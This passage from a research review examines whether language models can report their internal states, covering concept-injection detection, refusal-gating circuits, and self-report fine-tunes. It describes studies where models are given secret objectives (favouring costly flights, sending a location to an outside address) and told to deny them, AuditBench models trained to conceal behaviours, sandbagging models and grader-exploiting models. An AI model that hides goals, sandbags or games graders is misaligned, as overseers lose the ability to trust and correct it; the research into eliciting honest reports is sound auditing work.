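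Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 prompts, which combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background text. They measured accuracy by averaging the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so guessing gives 50%. A true description of the injection with no background text gave 50.1%, and adding the document raised this to 70%. The document's content mattered, since texts of similar length about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less.

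Whether the description was true may have mattered less. One description falsely claimed that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights towards a concept. With that description and the same document, accuracy was 84%, higher than with the true description. The model apparently can't tell what kind of change it is reporting.

A vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient also reached 84%, this time with meaningless filler text in place of the document. This wording may avoid a learned denial because it doesn't mention injected thoughts. But the model could also answer from the concept's ordinary influence on its processing, without detecting anything unusual, so the high score isn't clear evidence of detection.

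The same document had very different effects on other models:

| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama-3.3-70B did well with the plain prompt, but with the document it reported an injection in 97% of the cases where there was none. A researcher who used only the document would have concluded that Llama could not detect injections, and one who used only the plain prompt would have concluded the same about Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

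Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a shuffled list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They read its choice from layer 62 and calculated the mutual information, or how many bits the choice reveals about the injected concept. A perfect score would be 3.17 bits. The document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and a different prompt reached 1.66. With the document, though, the model chose "programming" or "truth" in 75% of trials, whatever the concept was. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such results show only that an injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

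Prompting worked poorly for a state more complex than a single concept, the broad misalignment that some models develop after training on insecure code. The researchers injected a vector for the difference between a misaligned model and the original, and in a second version they processed the first part of the conversation with the misaligned model. On average, these interventions raised the probability of "yes" by only 2.0 and 0.8 points on questions about the model's state. On ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, they raised it by 16.6 and 11.9 points. One poetic prompt produced a rise of 32.9 points on the questions about the model's state, but with so many prompts tested, a single success could easily be due to chance.

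### Adding worked examples

A model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In June 2026, a group of researchers used this to get reports about where and how strongly they had injected a concept. They tested five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families. Each example consisted of a short phrase with an injection and the correct answer, such as "early", "middle" or "late" for the layer. The model then had to label an injection of a concept that was not in any of the examples.

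With enough examples, all five models labelled the layer better than chance (one in three). Qwen3-32B reached perfect accuracy, followed by Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-8B, while the two Olmo models did worst. With few examples, every model except Gemma-4-31B scored below chance because it gave much of the probability to words that weren't valid labels, such as "Please" and "Sure". Part of the improvement therefore came from learning the answer format.

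Accuracy on strength also rose with the number of examples. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B became nearly perfect at telling low, medium and high strengths apart, and even a handful of examples improved their accuracy markedly. The researchers then tested strengths that the examples had not included. Both models switched from "low" to "medium" to "high" as the strength increased. The three weaker models did not generalise this way.

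The models generalised less consistently to new layers. Qwen3-32B usually chose the label that best fitted the layer. Gemma-4-31B separated early from late layers but rarely answered "middle", and the other models failed. The models could also have recognised the type of vector instead of its location, because the researchers recorded each concept's vector at the layer where they would inject it and adjusted its strength for that layer. For unseen layers, they reused the vector and strength from the nearest layer in the examples, which gives the same clue. However, the location must have had some influence, because in the first seven layers Qwen3-32B tended to answer "late" or "middle" even though the vector came from the early layer.

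The researchers interpret the results as evidence that the signal was already in the activations rather than created by a fine-tune. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that the models could already judge an injection's depth or strength. The activations from earlier examples remain available while a model answers, so the model could compare the new injection with the earlier ones and copy the label of the closest match, even if it had never sorted injections by strength before. This method would also work for many unseen strengths, because a new strength is usually closest to one of the three in the examples.

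Examples in a prompt can teach a model a rule, at least for the length of the conversation. Twenty examples with three possible labels provide up to 32 bits of information, which is more than enough to specify a simple rule.

Two studies of in-context learning suggest that examples mostly draw on abilities a model already has. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced a circuit for learning abstract rules in three model families. The circuit already worked while the models were still inaccurate. Copying activations from runs with examples into runs without them raised accuracy in the latter from 1% to 56%. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes both examples and vectors added to a model's activations as ways to change how strongly the model believes in concepts it already represents. On this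 account, behaviour should change suddenly once the prompt contains enough examples.

Neither study rules out that the examples teach the model something new. A general circuit for learning rules can pick up a rule the model has never followed, such as answering "yes" to every prompt about zebras. A better test would reverse the labels, so that the examples call strong injections "low" and weak ones "high". If the model learned the reversed labels just as quickly, it would probably be matching examples, but if it kept giving the correct labels for a while, it probably had some sense of injection strength to begin with.

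One of the June experiments avoids the problem because it worked without examples. The researchers asked the models to summarise a numbered amendment to the US constitution, or the next one if they sensed a particular injected emotion. Gemma-4-31B stayed clearly above the baseline even with only this instruction and no labelled injections to learn from, and it did especially well with anger. However, it may have treated the vector much like the word "anger" in the text, which would be enough to trigger the instruction without any awareness of an injection.

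### Suppressing refusals

Some edits to a model's activations require no examples of injections. For example, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the direction that drives refusals from Gemma3-27B's activations raised its detection rate to 63.8%. The share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the right concept rose less, from 4.6% to 24.1%, so the model failed to name the right concept in most of the additional detections.

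These figures are for an injection strength of 2, because the edited model became less coherent at higher strengths. At a strength of 4, the unedited model already detected 38% of injections. So one effect of the edit is that the model can report weaker injections than before.

Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models with a simpler version of the edit. At the best setting for each model, the detection rate minus false positives rose by 14.6 points (OLMo-3.1-32B) to 58.2 points (Gemma3-27B). Removing a random direction of the same size usually gave no improvement, so the gain isn't a general effect of disturbing the model. The false positive rates are imprecise because each setting had only ten trials without an injection.

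This is good evidence for a withheld report. The edit contains no information about which trials have an injection, and the researchers found the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The main alternative explanation is that injections already made "yes" more likely for some unrelated reason, and the edit made this visible by weakening the default "no". Other experiments on the unedited model make this explanation less likely, and injecting concepts into the edited model while asking it unrelated factual questions would test it directly.

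### How Gemma arrives at "no"

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, which processes each token position separately. In Gemma3-27B, detection depended mainly on the feed-forward networks. When Macar and colleagues replaced the output of layer 45's feed-forward network with its average from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. No other component had as large an effect.

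They then analysed these networks with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate the originals but split the computation into many features. Each feature responds to a particular, often recognisable pattern. Two groups of features were important.

**Gate features** push the answer towards "no". Many of them respond to ordinary text that leads up to a "no", such as "say no" or "look no further", so they are not specific to questions about injected thoughts. They are most active when there is no injection and become less active when researchers add or subtract a strong vector.

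**Evidence carriers** number in the hundreds of thousands. They are mostly in the layers just after the injection, and they become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is "granite", while others respond to exclamations or informal changes of topic. Each has only a small effect, but together they reduce the gates' activity. When that activity is low enough, the model stops defaulting to "no" and can report the injection.

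Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. Resetting up to 200 gate features to their activity without an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the quieter gate activity into trials without an injection, the model claimed an injection in up to 25.1% of them. They had to reset about 441,000 evidence carriers to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

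The model kept much of its information about the concept even when the gates stopped it from reporting the injection. The researchers wrote the opening of the answer, which affirmed an injected thought, and let the model finish it. The model named the right concept in 57.7% of trials normally and in 46.2% with the gates reset. This is a clear case of a latent signal, because information that let the model name the concept did not lead it to answer "yes" when asked whether a thought had been injected.

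The circuit also helps explain the 63 concepts that the model never detected, including "monuments". When Macar and colleagues removed the influence of the evidence carriers, the main gate became more active for "monuments", just as it did for concepts the model detected well. So the later layers were responding to the injection, but too weakly to suppress the gate enough. This means the model had an existing response to build on even though its detection rate was zero. The gate's activity explains only part of the difference between concepts, though, since its correlation with detection was −0.23.

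A general push towards "yes" doesn't explain these results, though it is enough to explain the apparent detections Hahami and colleagues measured in a small model. Resetting the features that most favoured "yes" made no real difference to detection. Macar and colleagues also took pairs of well-detected concepts and subtracted each concept's vector from the other's. The two resulting vectors point in opposite directions, so if detection depended on a single direction, at most one should trigger a report. Both triggered reports in 23.3% of pairs.

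### Reports that depend on a gate

Macar and colleagues' results suggest that gates help the model work out its report and don't only hide one it has already worked out. Quietening the gates in trials without an injection sometimes led the model to claim one anyway. If the gates only hid a finished report, the model would have had nothing to report in those trials. The fall in gate activity therefore seems to be part of the detection, with the gate setting how much evidence the model needs before it says yes.

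A study from September 2026 found a similar arrangement in attention heads. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues traced the gate to 32 heads in the middle layers of each model and the router to one or two heads in a later layer. Restoring the gate heads to their outputs from a run without an injection made the models answer "none", meaning that no token had changed, far more often:

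| Model | "None" after an injection | "None" with gate heads restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% |

The router heads mainly affect which position a model names. Zou and colleagues combined gate outputs from a run with an injection at one position with router outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router outputs' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate outputs' position in only 3% to 5%. But router outputs from a run with an injection were not enough to restore reporting when the gate outputs came from a run without one. The models still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of trials, even though the location was available late in the network.

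The study also compared concepts that the models located well with ones they located badly. Both groups changed the information available to the gate heads by similar amounts, with the leading change only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the well-located concepts. But the heads' queries, which determine what the heads attend to, responded to that change 1.20 to 1.80 times more strongly for the well-located concepts. A missing report can therefore result from a poor match between the state and the heads that read it. In such cases, encouraging the model to talk about its states may not help much. Training might have to adjust what the heads attend to, which is closer to creating a connection between the state and the report than to removing a denial.

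These heads are different components from the gate features in Gemma3-27B. The study also used smaller models, injections in the first few layers, and concepts chosen because the models located them well. Still, both studies found components that control whether a report appears and that are at least partly separate from the information about what was injected or where.

### Training a single vector

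Macar and colleagues added their trained bias vector to the output of a feed-forward network in Gemma3-27B at all times. This raised detection by about 75 percentage points on 100 held-out concepts. In layer 29, where the vector worked best, it also raised by 54.7 points the rate at which the model both detected and correctly named the concept.

The vector has only 5,376 parameters, compared with the model's 27 billion, but it was trained on 8,000 examples, ten with an injection and ten without for each of 400 concepts. That is more examples about injections than Rivera and Africa used for their LoRA adapters. The yes/no labels alone could supply up to 8,000 bits, and the vector could store over 10,000 at the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured in adapters. These figures don't rule out that training taught the model a new skill, and there is no sample-efficiency curve to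 show whether 50 examples would have worked as well.

A better argument for elicitation is that the vector is the same in every trial. It can't detect an injection by itself, so the rest of the network, which stayed fixed, must produce any difference between trials with and without an injection. The vector also improved detection of injections in layers after the one where it acts. Macar and colleagues conclude that it mainly amplifies existing components and lowers the threshold for a report.

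A constant vector can still create behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined models with backdoors, which are behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Adding one vector at all times was enough to produce such behaviour, even though it seems to require a rule about the trigger. The fixed network could already represent the trigger, and the vector changed how it responded. Similarly, Macar and colleagues' vector could have linked an existing signal to a new answer. That would be less than teaching the whole skill but more than unblocking a report.

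Their analysis of the vector's effects gives mixed evidence. The vector contains a component that favours "yes", which would help overcome the default "no". But with the vector added, the main gate was less active, and more of the effect on the answer came from features in layers 58 to 61, some of which had played no visible part before. The vector may therefore have done more than amplify the path the model already used to report injections.

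The vector did not improve self-reports in general. Macar and colleagues tested whether the model could tell its own answers from ones someone else had inserted. It recognised 36.3% of the inserted answers without the vector and 16.1% with it. They also gave the model hints and, when a hint changed its answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. With the vector, the share of these cases where it did fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on MMLU questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on harder science questions.

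Macar and colleagues attribute these losses to the short, confident target answers in the training data, and the model's responses did become about half as long. If the vector had removed a broad reluctance to talk about internal states, one might have expected some improvement on the other tasks. The results fit better with a narrow change that helps the model answer one kind of question.

### What post-training adds

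Much of this evidence suggests that a post-trained model can report more than it normally does, but it is less informative about where that ability came from. The pretrained version of Gemma3-27B could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. Its gates' characteristic response to injections was much weaker, and no single component had a clear effect on detection. The gates still worked in the model with refusals suppressed, so they are separate from the refusal mechanism. The most likely explanation is that post-training created the gates and also taught the refusals that limit their use.

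The training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B give a more detailed picture. The ability first appeared there after direct preference optimization, which also brought false positives down to almost zero. For each pair of answers, this method calculates the loss

loss = −log σ(β · [Δ(better) − Δ(worse)])

Here, Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, and β controls how strongly the method responds to the difference. The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better answer gains more probability than the worse one.

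To find out which part of this mattered, Macar and colleagues varied their brief fine-tune on 5,000 general-purpose pairs, starting from the supervised fine-tuned model. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points, and the share of injection trials in which the model detected and named the concept.

| Training of the supervised OLMo model | Detection minus false positives | Detected and named |
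|---|---|---|
| No further training | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Preference pairs in the correct order | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Preference pairs in random order | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Preference pairs in reverse order | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the better answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the worse answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |

The contrast between better and worse answers and the direction of that contrast were both essential. The exact form of the loss mattered less, since a different contrastive method gave +14.3. Randomly ordering the answers is a useful control because it keeps the same texts and formula but removes any consistent preference. However, it shuffles only judgements about ordinary answers, and the data never contained labels for injections.

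Training on preference pairs in random order brought the score close to zero, 12.1 points above the starting model. That is almost half of the 25.9-point improvement with the correct order. The starting model scored below zero because it claimed an injection less often when there was one, and a model whose claims had no connection to injections would score zero. Random preferences could therefore have raised the score by removing this misleading tendency, without bringing out any ability. Part of the improvement with correctly ordered pairs may have the same cause.

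Preference pairs without injections can't teach a model which trials contain an injection. Training on them could still produce a detector as a side effect, for example by strengthening a general habit of saying "no" unless something in the activations overrides it. Multilingual data alone gave +14.9, while safety data alone gave only +3.8, which lends little support to the idea that the model first had to learn how to talk about its own mind. Macar and colleagues did not identify how preference training produces the change.

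It is also unclear how much of the ability such a brief fine-tune can produce. Preference training on the pretrained version of Gemma3-27B gave +4.6 at best, compared with +38.2 for Google's own post-trained model. The outcome depended heavily on β, and one setting gave −4.9. Google's post-training evidently included something important that the 5,000 pairs lacked.

Researchers could learn more from the single vector by also training one in the pretrained Gemma3-27B on the same 8,000 examples. That model shows no discrimination and has only a weak version of the gate. If the vector worked about as well there, its success in the post-trained model would be little evidence of an existing ability to report injections. If it failed, the vector would seem to depend on something built in post-training, and the case for elicitation in the post-trained model would be considerably stronger.

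## Reports about behaviour trained into a model

An injected concept disappears when the experimenter stops adding the vector. Some researchers instead train a preference or a habit into a model, check that the model acts on it, and then ask the model to describe it. They know the right answer because they chose the behaviour. But the same training may also teach the model to describe the behaviour.

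### Preferences with random weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

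score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

Each *x* is the value of an attribute, normalised so that attributes are comparable. Suppose (with invented numbers) that Macbeth gives natural light a weight of +80 and floor area a weight of −60. A condo with 0.9 for light and 0.7 for area scores 72 − 42 = 30. One with 0.5 for light and 0.1 for area scores 40 − 6 = 34, so Macbeth chooses the smaller, darker one.

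Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. To check what the models had learned, they gave them new choices and used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained the models' decisions. In separate conversations, they asked the models to rate how heavily they weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The models could not work out the answer from their earlier choices, which were not in the conversation.

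Random weights also prevent a model from relying on common sense to guess correctly. Most people like high ceilings, so a model could describe an ordinary buyer's preferences without knowing anything about itself. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense would be wrong about half the time. Common sense could still help a little if some of the model's original preferences survived the training. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked the original models the same questions and compared their answers with the fine-tuned models' weights. The correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, was 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini.

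The fine-tuned models did much better, although nobody had trained them to report anything. Plunkett and colleagues then trained them on one accurate report for each of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50 characters.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the choices and the random weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports and choices, before report training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
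| Reports and choices, after report training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The 50 reports used in the second fine-tune contain none of the tested content. The researchers drew each character's weights independently, so Macbeth's weights can't be inferred from Thor's. Whatever the model knew about the held-out characters must therefore have come from the earlier training on choices. The second fine-tune could have made that knowledge easier to report, or it could have taught the model how to express the answer.

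A small fine-tune may improve a model's reports by teaching it how to use the answer scale. A question about "how heavily" the model weighs an attribute can be read as being about importance alone, but the scale also has a direction. A model that strongly prefers quiet condos might give noise a weight of 90 when the correct answer is −90. If a model knew every random weight but reported only its size, the expected correlation between its reports and the true weights would be zero. Fifty examples with positive and negative numbers could easily correct this misunderstanding. Training on the same reports attached to the wrong characters would show how much of the gain comes from learning the format.

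The result for native preferences is harder to interpret. These are preferences the models assume for 100 new characters without training on their choices. One example is which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The improvement shows that report training helps with more than preferences installed by fine-tuning. But the weights are no longer random, so a model could again do well by describing what the character would plausibly want. Learning the meaning of negative numbers would help here too, since most buyers dislike high prices and noise.

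### A report that bypasses the behaviour

Even an accurate report of random weights may not depend on the process that makes the choices. While learning Macbeth's choices, the model might also store something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" and repeat it when asked. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) calls this causal bypassing, meaning that an intervention makes the report accurate without acting through the state being reported. The training data would then cause both the choices and the report, but neither would depend on the other.

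This matters for Lindsey's grounding criterion, which requires that a different internal state would have led to a different description. Training the model on different weights would presumably change both its choices and its reports, but changing only the mechanism behind the choices might leave the reports the same. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their training may have taught the model to report accurately without introspecting.

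A fine-tune could still elicit a stored description, just as it can elicit any other fact. So training on the 50 report examples may be elicitation even if the models have no access to how they make decisions.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested self-reports about a meaningless behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of each answer would be an arbitrary label from a set of 50. Then they asked the model what its first or second word would be. The training had not included such questions, but the model predicted the labels better than it had before the fine-tune.

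For the first word, the experiment can hardly separate predicting the behaviour from performing it. A model that has learned to begin its answer to a question with a certain label will tend to do so again when the prompt also asks for a prediction. That label is the correct prediction, so the model gets credit even if it ignored the request to predict. The second word is a better test, because the model has to start its answer with a word it learned to put second. But Naphade and colleagues allowed the model to output only the 50 labels, which made this much easier because an association between the question and its label would be enough.

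They similarly describe the model as learning to use answers to prompts as answers to questions about those prompts. Unlike the held-out characters, the tested content was all in the training data. The fine-tune taught the model which label belonged to which question, and that same training produced the report. A useful control would ask for something else, such as a word the model will not use, while still allowing only the 50 labels. If the model gave the trained label anyway, it would not be predicting its answer.

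### Training a model to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) ran the closest existing test of a brief fine-tune on withheld reports. They trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, then tested whether it would admit to pursuing a secret objective. The secret objective corresponds to the hidden skill in a locked self-report, and an instruction to keep it confidential corresponds to the lock.

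Li and colleagues built a small training set of 770 examples by using each of 385 school-level questions twice. In one version, the model gives the right answer and then confirms that it was true, and in the other, it gives a wrong answer and then admits that it was false. The model trained on both the answers and the statements about them, so it learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. On new questions, it gave a false answer 39% of the time.

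The tests were very different from these short exchanges. In four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, the system prompt (instructions that the user does not see) gave the model a hidden objective. In one task, the model had to book flights for visitors while secretly favouring American Airlines, whose flights were far more expensive. In another, it had to send someone's location to an outside email address. The model was also told to deny having this objective. Afterwards, the researchers asked it to choose between two statements, one of which said that it had hidden goals.

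Li and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if the model reports most of its hidden objectives and most of its reports are correct. GPT-4.1 scored 0 before the fine-tune and 0.98 afterwards. They also divided each objective into three details and asked the model open-ended questions about the objective. The original model's answers revealed none of the details, while the fine-tuned model's answers revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task.

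The fine-tune probably improved the model's reports by making it more willing to give the correct answer. The gain cannot have come from learning the objective, because the system prompt stated it, the original model usually carried it out, and the training examples contained no hidden objectives. Learning the format is also unlikely to explain the detection result, since GPT-4.1 could already choose between two statements. This is therefore a much clearer case of elicitation than any of the fine-tunes on injected concepts. The fine-tuned model also completed its hidden objectives about as often as before, so the training changed the reports without removing the behaviour they described.

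Li and colleagues report a rate of **false admissions** of 0% to 1% with the main question when there was no hidden objective. Their detailed counts seem to come from a second wording of the question. On two of the four tasks, the model falsely admitted to a secret objective in 21 and 22 of 200 trials, or about 11%, and it made no false admissions on the other two. How reliable an admission is therefore depends on the question, even after the same fine-tune.

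In the main baseline, the researchers wrote an admission into an earlier turn as if GPT-4.1 had made it, then continued the questioning. GPT-4.1 still revealed nothing. Writing the opening of the model's answer is a stronger method, but the researchers could not do this with GPT-4.1. They tried it with Claude Sonnet 4, without fine-tuning, and recovered every detail in all four tasks. Claude was also more forthcoming than GPT-4.1 under ordinary questioning, revealing up to 40% of the details. When the system prompt supplied an innocent cover story, writing the opening of the answer recovered 40 to 48 percentage points less on three tasks, and Claude almost always mentioned the cover story. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mentioned it in only 10% to 32% of trials.

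### Why admitting mistakes transfers

GPT-4.1 was already good at the task that the fine-tune seems to teach. It had 98% accuracy before training, and 96% after, in judging whether an answer placed in the conversation was true. A plot of accuracy on factual admissions would therefore have shown no gain, even though the model went from almost never admitting hidden objectives to almost always admitting them.

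Li and colleagues suggest that the training worked because the model learned to give the false answers as well as the admissions that followed. When they trained it only on the false answers, its accuracy at judging them fell to about 73%. Learning to lie apparently made the model less honest about its lies, which training on the admissions could then correct. When they trained it only on the admissions, with the false answers supplied as context, the transfer largely disappeared. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of them.

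The transfer also depended on the labels. Li and colleagues used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to say that its usual answer was false, which was correct but contradicted what it seemed to believe, the transfer mostly disappeared. Much of it returned when they instead trained the model to defend its usual answer and call the correct one false. The model apparently learned to make its reports match its beliefs, even where the beliefs were wrong, and this was what transferred. Simply learning to say "No, that was false" can't explain the difference.

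Reversing just 10% of the admissions in the original data also reduced the transfer. The transfer is thus more sensitive to the labels than one might expect if almost any training could weaken a denial, as it could for some password-locked models. A fine-tune with poor labels could therefore fail to elicit a report that the model is able to give.

The fine-tuned model may have confessed partly because it had become less obedient, since the system prompt ordered it to keep its objective secret. When Li and colleagues gave the model system instructions that conflicted with the user's, the original followed the system instructions 72% of the time and the fine-tuned version 61%. They traced this decline to the training on false answers, which the transfer also depended on. They think disobedience contributed but was probably not the main cause. An 11-point drop looks too small to explain a change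 from no admissions to nearly all. Still, a test in which honesty does not require breaking an instruction would be cleaner.

The transfer also depended on how the researchers asked. Questions about honesty and compliance worked fairly well, but questions about harm worked poorly. Some objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were not obviously harmful, so a denial could be sincere. Li and colleagues also suspect that post-training makes models particularly reluctant to call themselves harmful. If so, a model can stop denying a state described in one way after fine-tuning but still deny the same state described in another.

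These reports concern something written in the prompt, so they only partly show how well models report on internal states. In one version of the experiment, the original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks, and the fine-tuned model then answered the questions with the conversation in its context. The fine-tuned model still did far better than the baselines, although it had not pursued the objective itself. Li and colleagues warn that the method may not work for objectives that come from training, because a model may pursue such an objective without being able to describe it.

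A natural extension would be to fine-tune a model that denies injected concepts on the same 770 examples. The examples contain no injections, so they could not teach the model which trials have one. An increase in correct reports without a similar increase in false ones would be good evidence that the model could already detect injections but had not been reporting them.

### One adapter for hundreds of models

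In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that a model had learned in training, with no objective in the prompt for it to read. They made 682 versions of existing models, each with its own behaviour, in eight categories. One version added errors when asked to fix spelling, another downplayed fire safety, and others had harmless quirks such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. Most of the experiments started from Llama-3.3-70B.

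Each version consists of the original model *M* and a small adapter Δᵢ that produces behaviour *i*. Shenoy and colleagues then trained one further adapter, *A*, to make all of the versions describe themselves. For a question *q* and a correct description *b*ᵢ, the loss is

loss = −log *p*(*b*ᵢ | *q*; *M* + Δᵢ + *A*)

averaged over the models and questions. Only *A* changes during this training. Because *A* is the same for every model, it can't contain the right answer for a particular one, and the information that distinguishes the fire-safety model from the tidal-pool model has to come from Δᵢ. A second stage used preference pairs to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

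The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours that separate training had taught them not to confess. The behaviours and the methods used to install them differed from those in the adapter's training. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best auditing tool. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, and the modest lead suggests that much of the information could be obtained without the adapter. However, with the adapter, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their behaviour at least once when researchers questioned them directly.

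The adapter worked unevenly on other models. One model had learned to exploit the flaws of an automated grader. It reported 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and two without it, but never mentioned the goal that connected them. Nine others had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. Shenoy and colleagues asked these models a fixed set of questions with the adapter attached, then had a language model condense the answers into five guesses. On average, at least one guess identified the failure to refuse 57.8% of the time, but the models did not mention the code even with the adapter.

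The results for Cedar and Oak, the two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, show how training examples can shape a report. With an adapter trained partly on other sandbagging models, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, versus 15.8% for comparable models that did not sandbag. But the answers usually described a password and a subject area, as in the adapter's training data, and neither matched the real behaviour. The adapter may have detected something like sandbagging but been unable to describe it correctly. Or it may have responded to some other similarity between these models and the ones it was trained on, and there were no harmless models of the same kind to rule this out.

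False reports are a general problem for the method. The adapter often produces descriptions from its training set when applied to models without the trained behaviours, especially the original model, which has no installed behaviour to report. Adding models with harmless roles to the training set reduced correct reports of misaligned behaviours on AuditBench from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, even though the tested models stayed the same. At least part of a report's success therefore depends on what the adapter learned from its training examples.

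### Whether the adapters elicit or teach

Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their adapters elicit a latent ability rather than teach a fundamentally new one. They base this mainly on how little of the adapter is necessary. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. A rank-1 adapter at one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance.

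This is good evidence that the information was already easy to use, but weaker evidence that the model could already give the report. As with the single vector trained on injections, the rest of the network must do most of the computation, but the vector could have linked an existing tendency to a new kind of answer.

The effects of training data give some support to both elicitation and teaching. Cutting the training samples for each model from 100 to 12 lowered the rate of correct descriptions by only 6%, but variety was important. In Qwen3-14B, an adapter trained on one category of behaviour correctly described 20.5% of held-out behaviours, and one trained on seven described 64.4%. If the models were merely unwilling to describe themselves, training on a single category might have been enough to change that. The adapters seem to have learned something from each new kind of behaviour, though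 some of it may have been the form that a description should take.

Model size had a similar effect. Without an adapter, Qwen3 models of all tested sizes described their behaviour less than 10% of the time. With one, the rate rose from 37.7% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 77.3% in the largest (14 billion). Models with similarly low rates without an adapter can therefore respond very differently to the same training. The larger models may have had more to elicit or may have learned the task better.

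Another argument comes from the logit lens. Shenoy and colleagues examined a model that had learned to add a caution label about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. When they asked it about itself without the adapter, words related to this quirk appeared in the middle layers and faded before the output. They take this as a sign that the model knows about its behaviour. But a model that adds safety warnings to everything it writes should have such words active whenever it writes, so the signal may come from the quirk itself rather than from knowledge of it. In that case, the adapter turned a tendency to add warnings into a statement about adding them.

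One experiment by Shenoy and colleagues comes closer to the situation of an ordinary model. They started with a model that already had an AuditBench behaviour, made versions of it with additional behaviours, and trained the adapter on those versions. All of them had the original behaviour, but none of the correct answers used in training mentioned it. With the adapter, 8% to 10% of answers still described the original behaviour, compared with 22% to 26% when they installed the behaviour after training the adapter.

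The drop is unsurprising, because each example trained the adapter to leave the older behaviour out. The remaining reports are interesting, particularly since the model never gave them without the adapter. But interpreting them also requires knowing how often the adapter attributes these two behaviours to models that don't have them, because the 8% to 10% could include lucky guesses. The experiment shows that an adapter trained on recently installed behaviours may do considerably worse on older ones, which are of most interest in an ordinary model.

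### When the report shares its computation with the decision

None of these experiments shows that a report depends on the process it describes. To test this, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) proposes comparing the parts of a model that matter when it makes a decision with the parts that matter when it reports on that decision. If the report depends on the decision process, the two sets should overlap.

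The researchers first needed models that made similar choices but differed in how well they reported those choices. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters with random weights, much as Plunkett and colleagues had, but never on reports. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the weights well (correlation 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). Further training on choices made the reports accurate, raising the two correlations to 0.92 and 0.83.

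The difference seems to lie partly in where the model stores the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained adapter layer by layer, the later model lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the other one. They suggest that a preference must be available early enough for the model's existing machinery to put it into words. An experiment with the 40-layer Qwen3-14B supports this. Its reports were poor when the researchers trained all layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers didn't help.

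This is what we would expect to see if a latent signal had no route to the answer. The model has the preference and acts on it, but the information arrives too late to shape the report. However, when Atkinson and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. So even the early model could report its preferences fairly accurately if it reasoned first, perhaps by imagining some choices and inferring its preferences from them.

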